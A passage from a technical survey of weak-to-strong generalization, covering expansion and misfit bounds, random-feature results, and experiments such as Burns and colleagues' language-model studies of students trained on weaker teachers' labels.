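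Lang and colleagues therefore allow the student to give a different label to up to a share η of an example's neighbours, weighted by probability. If an example and a randomly chosen neighbour get different labels with probability γ, then by Markov's inequality at most a share γ/η of examples exceed this limit. For γ = 0.5% and η = 5%, that is at most 10% of examples. With α = 0.11 and c = 0.85, this adds about 2.3 percentage points to the bound of Theorem B.1.

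In exchange, expansion has to be robust, because the neighbours that the student labels differently might be exactly the ones in W that it should have corrected. The definition therefore weights each pair of neighbours by the product of their probabilities and removes the pairs whose loss shrinks the neighbourhood most, up to a share η of the total weight. The remaining neighbourhood must still be at least c times as large as V, in relative terms. Suppose 99% of the weight on V's pairs connects it to ten of the teacher's mistakes and the other 1% connects it to a thousand more. The ordinary neighbourhood includes all 1,010, but with η = 1% only the ten count.

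η cannot be too large, because if less than a share η of V's weight leads to W, one can remove all of those links, and nothing is left to expand into. When neighbours are spread evenly over the covered examples and the teacher's error is 11%, η must be below about 11%. So when the teacher makes few mistakes, the student must be consistent with nearly all neighbours.

With these changes, both theorems keep the same form. Lang and colleagues show that a version of Wei and colleagues' bound can be relaxed in the same way, so average-case consistency isn't limited to one direction of expansion.

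### The bounds on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the bounds on the SentenceBERT student. They trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, and used the other 20% to decide when to stop. Even that decision relied on the rule's labels, so the student saw no correct labels. The table gives the worst value over the five runs for disagreement and student error, and the smallest for c:

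| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error, covered | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Estimated c from G into W | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement with teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Calculated bound, covered | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student error, covered | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Calculated bound, uncovered | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student error, uncovered | 0.16 | 0.29 |

For covered negative reviews, the calculated bound is less than half of the teacher's error, and the student corrects most of the teacher's mistakes. For covered positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student's worst run is slightly less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases with pseudo-label correction from cases without it. They base this conclusion on two classes in one dataset. The contrast depends on using the worst run, since the student's average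 error on covered positive reviews is 30.9%, two points below the teacher's.

The figure of 0.04 is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, which gives an average accuracy of 95.5% on these reviews with a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs. With that spread, at least one run must have had an error above 5%, slightly more than the calculated bound. The two tables may describe different runs or samples.

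All four calculated bounds leave out inconsistency. Putting the estimated c, α and D into Theorem B.1 with R = 0 gives 0.050 and 0.374, which match the reported values after rounding. Lang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that they ignore the inconsistency term because they want evidence of expansion. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the reported figures as upper limits.

The omitted term matters more in some cases than in others. For covered negative reviews, each percentage point of inconsistency adds about 0.23 points to the bound, which stays below the teacher's error until roughly a quarter of the reviews are inconsistent. For covered positive reviews it adds about 0.65 points. The bound for uncovered negative reviews is much more fragile, because the mistakes there expand into G with a factor of only 0.16. Each point of inconsistency adds about four points, so a share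 of about 3% would push the bound past 50%. (This figure comes from an intermediate step of the proof, because the printed coefficient turns negative for these factors.)

### How Lang and colleagues estimated expansion

A sample of reviews almost never contains two that are paraphrases of each other, so the expansion factor can't be measured directly from the data. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours. For example, they started with a negative review that called watching the film "an incredible burden", which the rule mislabels as positive. They used a paraphrasing model to rewrite it without either keyword, then had GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence to include "horrible", which produced a neighbour that the rule labels correctly. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that rewriting hadn't changed the sentiment, though the classifier is wrong on about 10% of reviews.

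For a set V in G, the estimated factor is

(share of W whose generated neighbour lies in V) / (share of G that lies in V)

Using one generated neighbour per review can only underestimate the true neighbourhood, since a review may have other neighbours in V.

The theorem needs the smallest expansion factor c over all the sets that any student in the class could produce. Finding the worst-expanding set among all subsets is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient exact method. Lang and colleagues leave open whether the search is easier when restricted to sets that a student could produce. They instead took the smallest value from the five students they trained. Any two of these students share at least three quarters of their training data, so they probably produce similar sets. A wider search could find a smaller c, which would raise the bound.

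Lang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an estimate from a sample can't be much higher than the true factor for any set in the family. The error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size but grows with the student's VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings it can produce. For a linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 features, the guarantee would need hundreds of thousands of reviews from W to be useful. The test set has only about a hundred negative reviews that the rule mislabels.

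The estimate can also lead to an impossible bound. If V is the set of reviews in G that the student labels correctly, the factor is the student's accuracy on the generated neighbours divided by its accuracy on G. Every generated neighbour contains the keyword that gives the right answer, so the word-count student, which copied the rule, would label them all correctly. Its estimated c would be 1 and its disagreement 0. Leaving out inconsistency, Theorem B.1 would then bound its error on covered negative reviews by −0.14, when the actual error is 0.11.

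This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the word-count student changes its answer whenever a paraphrase swaps the keyword. But it shows that a high estimated c alone can't distinguish a student that corrects the rule from one that copies it. The argument also depends on how consistently the student labels paraphrases. The generated pairs could already be used to test this by measuring how often the SentenceBERT student changes its label between the original reviews and their rewrites.

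### Later work on covered and uncovered examples

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) describe data in which this expansion could arise. Some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. Suppose a weak teacher can recognise animals by the texture of their fur but not by their outlines. It labels drawings fairly accurately when they show both texture and outline. The student can learn the outlines from these labelled drawings and then classify drawings that show only an outline.

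Their theorem requires expansion from correctly labelled overlap examples, which contain both patterns, into mislabelled examples with only the hard one. Let ε be the teacher's error on hard-only examples of a class and D_hard the student's disagreement with it there. Let D_over and R_over be the student's disagreement and inconsistency on the correctly labelled overlap examples. The student's error on hard-only examples is then at most

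D_hard + ε − 2cε(1 − D_over − R_over)

This is the inequality E ≤ D + α − 2αk from the earlier proof, where k is at least c(1 − D_over − R_over). For instance, if ε is 0.4, D_hard is 0.35, c is 0.8, D_over is 0.05 and R_over is 0, the bound is about 14%.

Shin and colleagues also propose a way to find overlap examples. Their method treats examples with low teacher confidence as hard-only, then searches the rest for those whose features most resemble the hard-only ones. They use it to choose which of several data sources to draw from, and they report that students improve on their teachers where overlap is common. They advise collecting more overlap data, which addresses c directly, while most other methods try to reduce α.

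Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels is the most common way to reduce α. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) cites both of Lang and colleagues' bounds to justify it. The bounds only partly support filtering, because a discarded example moves from the covered set to the uncovered one, where the student's error depends on links back to the remaining labels. If the filter removes most examples of an unusual style, α falls but those links may disappear.

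*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, using the teacher's internal representations. Students trained only on the trusted labels often did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Using each student as the next teacher improved results further. The selection favoured easier examples, so these students must have relied on coverage expansion for many of the harder ones. These results are stronger practical evidence for coverage expansion than the IMDb test, though they don't show that expansion in Lang and colleagues' sense is the cause.

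The theory has also influenced work outside classification. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) use the general-purpose Segment Anything Model as a teacher to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brains. This teacher handles overlapping nuclei badly. Bai and colleagues filter its outlines by simple rules and paste nuclei over one another to create artificial overlaps. They also exclude concave outlines, which usually come from overlapping nuclei, from the outline loss. The student trained on 2,494 image tiles without human annotation and outperformed five existing methods. Some of the improvement may come from the artificial overlaps, whose true outlines are roughly known. The theorems also cover only class labels.

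Other recent theories explain strong students without expansion. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in regression models that a student can make up for a teacher with too little regularisation. In another of the paper's models, the student learns easy features from the teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard ones. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds settings where the error of a two-layer student with random features scales as the square of the teacher's. In Theorem B.1, by contrast, the lowest possible bound for a fixed c is proportional to the teacher's error. The quadratic result requires a particular kind of target function and assumes that the features behave like Gaussian ones, whereas expansion requires no specific distribution.

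For a given α and c, more disagreement between student and teacher raises Lang and colleagues' error bound, because some of the labels the student changes may be new mistakes. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) instead uses this disagreement to measure how much the student has gained.

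## Bounds that subtract the student's disagreement with the teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the first bound of this kind. It applies to models that predict a number instead of a class, such as the age of the animal in a drawing. Write E[…] for an average over the target distribution, and measure error by the squared difference from the true value y(x):

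SE(T) = E[(T − y)²], SE(S) = E[(S − y)²], Misfit = E[(S − T)²]

The student chooses from a fixed class of functions the one with the smallest misfit. If the class is convex and contains the truth, then

SE(S) ≤ SE(T) − Misfit

A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions of a fixed set of features form a convex class, so the theorem covers the common practice of training only the last layer of a pretrained network.

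If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. For example, let u and v be independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the truth be y = u. The teacher predicts u + 0.39v + 0.32uv, so its error is 0.39² + 0.32², or about 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The student can use any weighted sum of u and v, but not their product, so its best fit to the teacher is u + 0.39v. The missing product term gives a misfit of about 0.10, and the remaining 0.39v gives the student an error of about 0.15.

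### Proof by projection

The student is the point of the class closest to the teacher, known as the projection of the teacher onto the class. Since the class is convex and contains y, it also contains S + w(y − S) for every w between 0 and 1. None of these functions can be closer to the teacher than S is, so

Misfit ≤ E[(S + w(y − S) − T)²] = Misfit + 2w · E[(y − S)(S − T)] + w² · SE(S)

Subtracting the misfit, dividing by w and letting w shrink to zero gives E[(y − S)(S − T)] ≥ 0. Now split the teacher's error at S:

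SE(T) = SE(S) + Misfit + 2 · E[(y − S)(S − T)] ≥ SE(S) + Misfit

which is the theorem. Geometrically, the angle at S between the truth and the teacher is at least 90 degrees, so the side from teacher to truth is the longest.

For a linear class, the angle is 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality. No student can then guarantee a lower error from the same information. In the example, u + 0.78v is also in the class and is as far from the teacher as the real truth. By the two-truths argument, any student's errors under these two truths add up to at least 0.30.

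### What happens when a premise fails

**If the student can copy the teacher**, the misfit is zero and the bound equals the teacher's error. In the example, adding the product uv as a third feature lets the student represent more functions, and its error rises from 0.15 to 0.25. A useful student must be able to represent the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes.

**The truth lies outside the class.** Let ε be the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in the class. Charikar and colleagues prove that the bound grows by a term of order √ε. Working through the geometry gives an explicit version:

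SE(S) ≤ SE(T) − Misfit + 2√(ε · Misfit)

With a teacher error of 0.25 and a misfit of 0.10, the bound is 0.21 for ε = 0.01 and 0.25 for ε = 0.025. The student is guaranteed to improve on the teacher only if the misfit exceeds 4ε. If the teacher has zero error, the misfit equals the student's error.

Charikar and colleagues tested this case by swapping the two networks in a simulation, so that the better one taught the worse one. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy. This also happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, because the larger network learned a poorer representation than the smaller one. A misfit of 0.10 can therefore accompany a gain or a loss in accuracy, and unlabelled data alone isn't enough to tell which.

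The original misfit inequality can fail when the student's function class isn't convex. Suppose the student can choose only between the truth and one other function, and the teacher lies on the line between them, at a squared distance of 0.25 from the truth and 0.10 from the alternative. The student picks the alternative, and its error is (√0.25 + √0.10)² ≈ 0.67. In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the gain still matched the misfit for three non-convex classes, made by adding a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function to the output. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a different misfit bound that doesn't assume convexity.

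**Training stops short of the minimum.** Suppose the lowest possible misfit is 0.09 and the student's is 0.10. The exact minimiser has an error of at most 0.16. By the projection argument, the actual student is within a squared distance of 0.01 of the minimiser, so its error can be as high as (0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.25, which cancels the whole guaranteed gain. Finite samples have a similar effect. In the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the sampling terms shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as much data.

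### Why disagreement raises one bound and lowers another

For a fixed teacher and a fully consistent student, Wei and colleagues' lemma says

Err(S) ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) · Disagreement − Err(T)

Both signs are opposite to those in the misfit inequality. In the running example, with a teacher error of 16% and c = 6, increasing the disagreement from 16% to 18% raises this bound from 6.4% to 9.2%.

The two results don't conflict, because each starts from a different exact identity. In a two-class problem, call a label "shared" if student and teacher are both wrong, and "spoiled" if only the student is wrong. Then for every student,

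Err(S) = Err(T) − Disagreement + 2 · share spoiled

Err(S) = Disagreement − Err(T) + 2 · share shared

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 16% of the examples, and the student corrects 12% and spoils 2%. The disagreement is 14%, and both models are wrong on 4% of the examples. The first identity gives 16 − 14 + 2 × 2 = 6%, and the second gives 14 − 16 + 2 × 4 = 6%.

Either identity becomes a bound once something limits its last term. Expansion limits the shared mistakes of a consistent student to Disagreement/(c − 1), and inserting this into the second identity gives the lemma. Projection limits the counterpart of the spoiled labels. For squared loss, the first identity reads

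SE(S) = SE(T) − Misfit + 2 · E[(S − y)(S − T)]

If all labels are 0 or 1, the product (S − y)(S − T) is 1 where the student is wrong and the teacher is right, and 0 otherwise. With numerical predictions the product can also be negative, and the projection argument proves that its average is never positive. This argument doesn't apply to hard labels because they don't form a convex class. Averaging two labellings gives 0.5 wherever they differ, and a hard label must be 0 or 1.

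The choice of student matters as much as the loss. Wei and colleagues' lemma holds for every classifier, so it can be used to compare different students of the same teacher, but the misfit inequality holds only for the student with the smallest misfit in its class. If the student in the worked example moves from u + 0.39v to u + 0.59v, its misfit rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Subtracting the new misfit from the teacher's error would suggest an error of 0.11, but the actual error is 0.35. Making a given student disagree more with the teacher is therefore not a way to improve it. A larger misfit indicates a greater improvement over the teacher only when it is the smallest that the class allows, because the student then cannot reproduce some of the teacher's errors.

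### How well the misfit predicts the gain

In their main simulations, Charikar and colleagues pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student, then trained only a linear layer on top of each for 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When the student's features can represent the truth, this equality follows from the geometry of a linear class, so the result mainly confirms that training came close to the minimum. The match is more informative in the simulations where the student's features were imperfect, because the extra term could have been large there.

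They also trained a molecule model, MolBERT, on labels from eight or fewer much smaller transformers, to predict properties such as solubility. They proposed choosing the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is lowest. The table shows how this worked on three datasets, with squared errors averaged over three data splits:

| Dataset | Lowest value of teacher error − misfit | Error of that student | Lowest error of any student |
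|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on two of the datasets. But the formula failed as an upper limit on the error for all three chosen students, and a negative limit is impossible. If a student class contains the truth, its minimum misfit can't exceed the teacher's error, because the truth's misfit equals that error. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms for an imperfect student class and a finite sample are too large to ignore here. The rule also has limited practical use, because anyone with the labelled data to measure the teacher's error could usually measure the students' errors directly.

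### Cross-entropy and other losses

Mulgund and Pabbaraju, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to Bregman divergences. Such a divergence measures how far a convex function ψ at one point lies above its tangent at another:

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b) · (a − b)

Choosing ψ(a) = a² gives the squared difference. Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities, which equals cross-entropy minus a term that doesn't depend on the model. The projection argument works for all of these, so if the class is convex and contains the truth,

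E[D(y, S)] ≤ E[D(y, T)] − E[D(S, T)]

where S minimises E[D(S, T)]. The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Ordinary training on soft labels minimises KL(T, S), while the theorem requires KL(S, T).

For example, suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for every drawing, and the teacher assigns 90% to half of the drawings and 50% to the other half. The student must give every drawing the same probability.

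| Training objective | Student's prediction | Teacher's loss − misfit | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(S, T), as the theorem requires | 75% | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| KL(T, S), ordinary cross-entropy | 70% | 0.082 | 0.116 |

The losses are KL divergences from the truth, and the teacher's loss is 0.184. Both students improve on the teacher, but only the student with the reversed objective satisfies the inequality.

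Convexity is harder to achieve for classifiers than for regression, because the average of two logistic functions isn't a logistic function. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic classifiers on the student's features. This adds an error term of order √(C/k) for C classes, so halving it takes four times as many classifiers.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with k = 100, using GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions of GPT-2 as students. On all four text datasets, every student had a lower loss than the teacher, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. One reason was that the students couldn't represent the true labels, since even training on those labels left a substantial loss. When they measured errors against the best student's predictions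 instead of the true labels, the gain and misfit agreed more closely. This comparison ensures that the student can represent the target, so it supports the geometric argument but doesn't show how much a student gains on the real task.

The bound also applies to the loss, not the number of mistakes. Suppose a teacher gives the right class a probability of 51% on nine examples and 1% on a tenth. A student that gives the right class 90% on eight of these examples and 40% on the other two has a quarter of the teacher's cross-entropy but makes two mistakes instead of one.

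### Random features and powers of the teacher's error

The misfit bound still contains the teacher's full error, and it doesn't predict how large the misfit will be. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the student's gain over the teacher can be calculated. Teacher and student are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The teacher has few units and fits the true values as well as those units allow. The student has far more units and learns from the teacher's outputs by gradient descent, starting from zero and stopping early.

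With the target scaled to a mean square of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the student's error can fall to

- SE(T)^1.49 for ReLU networks, assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones
- SE(T)² for linear networks

They also prove a limit: the student's error is never below ¾ · SE(T)², whenever training stops. The final bound therefore contains a power of the teacher's error. With all constants set to 1, the two powers give:

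| Teacher error | Power 1.49 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.0034% | 0.0001% |

The square has a simple origin when the target is a single direction in which the student learns, meaning an eigenfunction of its kernel. Let e be the teacher's error. Because the teacher is the projection of the truth onto its own units, it has the form

T = (1 − e) · y + rest

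where the rest is uncorrelated with y and has a mean square of e(1 − e). The teacher's error then has two parts, e² from shrinking the truth and e(1 − e) from the rest. For e = 0.16, they are 0.026 and 0.134. Gradient descent learns some directions much faster than others. If the student stops after it has learned the direction of y but before it has learned the rest, only the error of 0.026 remains. It can't go lower, because training on the teacher's outputs never makes the component along y larger than the teacher's.

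If training continues, the student eventually copies the teacher, since a wide enough network can represent it. The misfit falls to zero and the error returns to 0.16. At the ideal stopping time, the misfit is 0.134, exactly equal to the gain. Early stopping therefore has the same effect as restricting the student to a smaller convex class that contains the truth but not the teacher's other errors.

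Oliveira and Paquette raise the exponent for ReLU networks from 1.49 to 2, which matches the limit. The target is a spherical harmonic, a wave-like function on the sphere whose degree k measures its complexity. In d dimensions, a teacher with d^α units has an error of order d^−(α − k) when α is above k. With d = 100, k = 1 and 10,000 units, the errors are on the order of 1% for the teacher and 0.01% for the student. If α is below k, the teacher learns almost nothing about the target, so its error is close to 1 and squaring it gives almost no improvement.

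Their result applies to formulas that approximate the two errors. They assume that real ReLU networks follow these formulas, and their simulations agree closely. The improvement can be smaller than quadratic when the target mixes several degrees, because each degree needs its own stopping time. By the time the student has learned the most complex part, it may have copied many of the teacher's simpler mistakes.

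Two other papers reach related conclusions for linear models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that early stopping can filter out the teacher's noise in directions where the data vary little, which lowers the student's error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) approximates the student's error for finite samples when training penalizes large weights instead of stopping early. According to Oliveira and Paquette, this paper shows that the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as the models and datasets grow.

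### An accurate student of a nearly random teacher

The teacher's error doesn't appear in the final result of *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024). Frei and colleagues also removed it, but they needed a very accurate first teacher. In Wu and Sahai's model, the student's error can approach zero as the problem grows, even though the teacher's error approaches 50%.

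Each example is a list of independent Gaussian features, and its class is the sign of one of them. Both models give extra variance to a small group of features that includes that one, but the effect is much stronger in the student's pretrained representation. Each model then uses the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The teacher trains on n correct labels and the student on a larger number of pseudo-labels.

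For one choice of their parameters, the teacher has n² features and the student n³, and both favour the same n^0.7 of them. A favoured feature has about n^0.4 times the variance of an ordinary one for the teacher, and n^1.4 times for the student. Wu and Sahai's theorem then gives these limits as n grows:

| Number of pseudo-labels | Teacher error | Student error |
|---|---|---|
| Between n and n^1.3 | 50% | 50% |
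| Between n^1.3 and n^1.6 | 50% | 0% |

The only threshold is on the number of pseudo-labels, and it rises as the teacher's representation favours the important features less. The teacher's weights point very slightly towards the important feature, and most of their length is spread over a huge number of others. With enough pseudo-labels, the student learns this slight tendency because its representation magnifies the important feature, while the teacher's errors remain spread over features that have little influence on the student's predictions.

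This student fits every pseudo-label in its training set, so its training misfit is zero, but it disagrees with the teacher on about half of new examples. Fitting the teacher perfectly on a sample therefore doesn't rule out improving on it, as copying it everywhere would. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives more general conditions under which a student can fit almost any pseudo-labels on its training set, so a low training loss alone is weak evidence of how much of the teacher the student has copied.

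The result relies on strong assumptions, particularly that the true class depends on a single favoured feature. Wu and Sahai argue that without this alignment, the student's error would usually move between two intermediate values instead of dropping from 50% to zero. In their simulations with n = 50, the teacher performed close to chance and the student improved gradually as the number of pseudo-labels grew.

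The student also needs a better representation than the teacher. If their representations are the same, the student succeeds under the same condition as the teacher, so a nearly random teacher can't improve a copy of itself. In Oymak and Gulcu's mixture of two Gaussian classes, by contrast, a poor model could improve by labelling enough fresh data, because the unlabelled examples form two clusters that help locate the boundary. In Wu and Sahai's model, the unlabelled examples form a single Gaussian cloud with no gap between the classes, so the extra information has to come from the student's pretraining.

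## Experiments that vary the strength of the teacher

The theorems above require very different teachers, from one that makes fewer than two mistakes in a thousand to one that barely beats chance. Experiments with language models give a rough idea of what happens with teachers in between. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published a large set of these experiments in December 2023, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

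They applied the procedure from the first section, in which a small fine-tuned model labels examples for a larger one, to many pairs of sizes on three kinds of task:

- 22 text datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, each converted into a two-class problem with balanced classes
- chess puzzles, where the model must give the best next move
- reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred

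### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues compare each student with its teacher and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher accuracy)

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a smaller experiment on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear classifiers on features from two newer networks, which had learned from images without labels. Accuracies are in per cent:

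| Student's network | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

The second student's PGR is 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. This student is more accurate than the first but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

The PGR can also rise when the teacher gets worse. Suppose the ceiling is 90%, and replacing an 80% teacher with a 60% one lowers the student's accuracy from 84% to 75%. The PGR rises from 40% to 50%, although the student's error rises from 16% to 25%. The theorems limit the student's error, so testing them with a PGR also requires the accuracies used to compute it.

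### Results by task

Students were more accurate than their teachers in nearly every setting, but the size of the improvement varied greatly:

| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Above 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to more than 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
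| Reward modelling | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Little or no improvement |

Larger teachers also led to a higher PGR on text classification and chess. The three tasks differ in many ways, so these results don't explain why text classification worked so much better than reward modelling. Burns and colleagues list this as an open question.

The chess results also show that PGR can be positive even when training on the teacher's labels makes the student worse. Some students of much weaker teachers were more accurate than those teachers but less accurate than the same large model without fine-tuning.

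Since small gaps worked better on chess, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in three steps. Starting with the smallest, each model taught a slightly larger one, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. The same method gave only small improvements on text and none on reward modelling. A chain of increasingly large models therefore helps in some cases, much as a chain of intermediate domains does, although here the domain stays the same.

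### Copied mistakes and the confidence loss

A perfect student would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of the examples in a two-class task and the student agrees with it on 82%. The teacher is wrong on 30% but the student changes only 18% of the labels, so it must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 12% of the examples. By the identities in the previous section, the share of repeated mistakes is also 12 percentage points larger than the share of new ones.

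The student copied the teacher more as training went on. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all of the data once. On text, stopping at the best moment, which can only be found with correct labels, would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Stopping according to the teacher's labels, as Burns and colleagues did in their main text experiments, captured only about a third of this gain. The pattern resembles the one described by the theory of early stopping for random features, in which the student learns the truth before it learns the teacher's other errors.

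To reduce copying, they added a confidence loss:

Loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own label)

Here CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own label is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α on the student's own labels rises early in training to 0.5, so they count as much as the teacher's. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75, so their own labels count three times as much as the teacher's. The rounding threshold is set so that half of the examples in every batch get each label, because the classes are known to be balanced.

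With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on text from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it performed slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Where the loss helped, it did so mainly by making the student repeat fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the teacher's labels. In a two-class task, this can happen only if the student corrects more than half of the teacher's mistakes.

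Even without the confidence loss, larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. The disagreement between student and teacher after training is the classification counterpart of the misfit. On text, both this disagreement and the PGR grew with student size, as the misfit inequality would suggest. On chess, the disagreement grew but the PGR fell. A larger disagreement therefore doesn't reliably indicate a larger gain, particularly on chess, where student and teacher can choose different moves that are both wrong.

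A student that copies its teacher's mistakes may still learn useful internal features. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the teacher's labels and then fitted a new linear layer to correct labels. These models averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a linear layer on the original features and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels had improved the features, so part of the student's remaining error came from how it used those features.

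### The same error rate with different mistakes

Changing a teacher's size affects both its error rate and the kind of mistakes it makes. To separate the two, Burns and colleagues ran experiments that kept the error rate fixed. In the simplest experiment, the student was a linear classifier on a language model's features for science questions. Each teacher was a linear classifier limited to the first k of the same features, so the student could represent it exactly. The teachers trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled about 13,000 new examples.

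| Pseudo-labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The teacher's own predictions | Close to the teacher's |
| Correct labels, with random flips at the teacher's error rate | Well above that of the labels |
| Predictions of a 300-feature teacher, with added random flips | Close to that of the 300-feature teacher |

The first two results match the second section's contrast between fixed teachers and random noise. The third follows from the same identity, with the teacher in place of the truth, so the student disagrees least with the noisy labels when it copies the teacher. For example, suppose the 300-feature teacher is wrong on 20% of the examples and noise flips a random 20% of its labels, leaving 32% of the labels wrong. With enough data, the student's error falls to about 20%, which is far better than the labels but no better than the teacher.

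They then fine-tuned language models on several datasets, keeping the share of wrong labels the same as a real weak teacher would produce. The mistakes were random in some label sets, and in others they fell on the longest or shortest examples, or on those where the ceiling model was least certain or most confidently correct. The PGR differed greatly between these sets. Students trained on labels with random mistakes often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a real weak teacher's labels often improved and then began to copy its mistakes. Copying began much sooner when all of the longest examples had wrong labels.

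The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell almost to zero:

| Training method | Ordinary questions | Questions with the teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 20% | 0.2% ± 0.3 |
| With the confidence loss | About 80% | 4.6% ± 10.8 |

The teacher's error was the same in both columns, but the student could now match every label by reading it. Similarly, the misfit inequality does not guarantee any gain for a student that can represent its teacher.

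These experiments are the most direct evidence in this section that the teacher's error rate doesn't determine the student's. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) makes a related point about theory, listing pseudo-labelling among the sources of noise whose flip rate need not be fixed. When the teacher supplies probabilities, even its error rate and pattern of mistakes together may not be enough to determine the student's error rate. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher's calibration matters too. If a teacher is well calibrated, the answers it gives a 70% probability, for example, are right 70% of the time.

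In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example with squared loss and linear students that compares two cases. The teachers' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest part of the teachers' error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

Unlabelled data can't always show which teacher is better for a given student. In another of their examples, the first teacher's student has an error of 4.25 and the second teacher's has 8.25 under one possible truth, and the figures are reversed under another, even though the inputs and all of the predictions are the same in both cases. This is the two-truths argument applied to the choice of teacher. Correct labels can show which teacher is better. With m teachers, the number of labels needed depends on at most m − 1 unresolved directions, however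 many features the student has.

### Overlap between the errors of teacher and student

A student can't copy knowledge that its teacher lacks, but it might already have that knowledge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether students gain more from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own. They used four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion. They ran all 12 pairs on 15 of the text tasks from Burns and colleagues, training the students with the confidence loss.

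They measured similarity before the student trained on any of the teacher's labels, using

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

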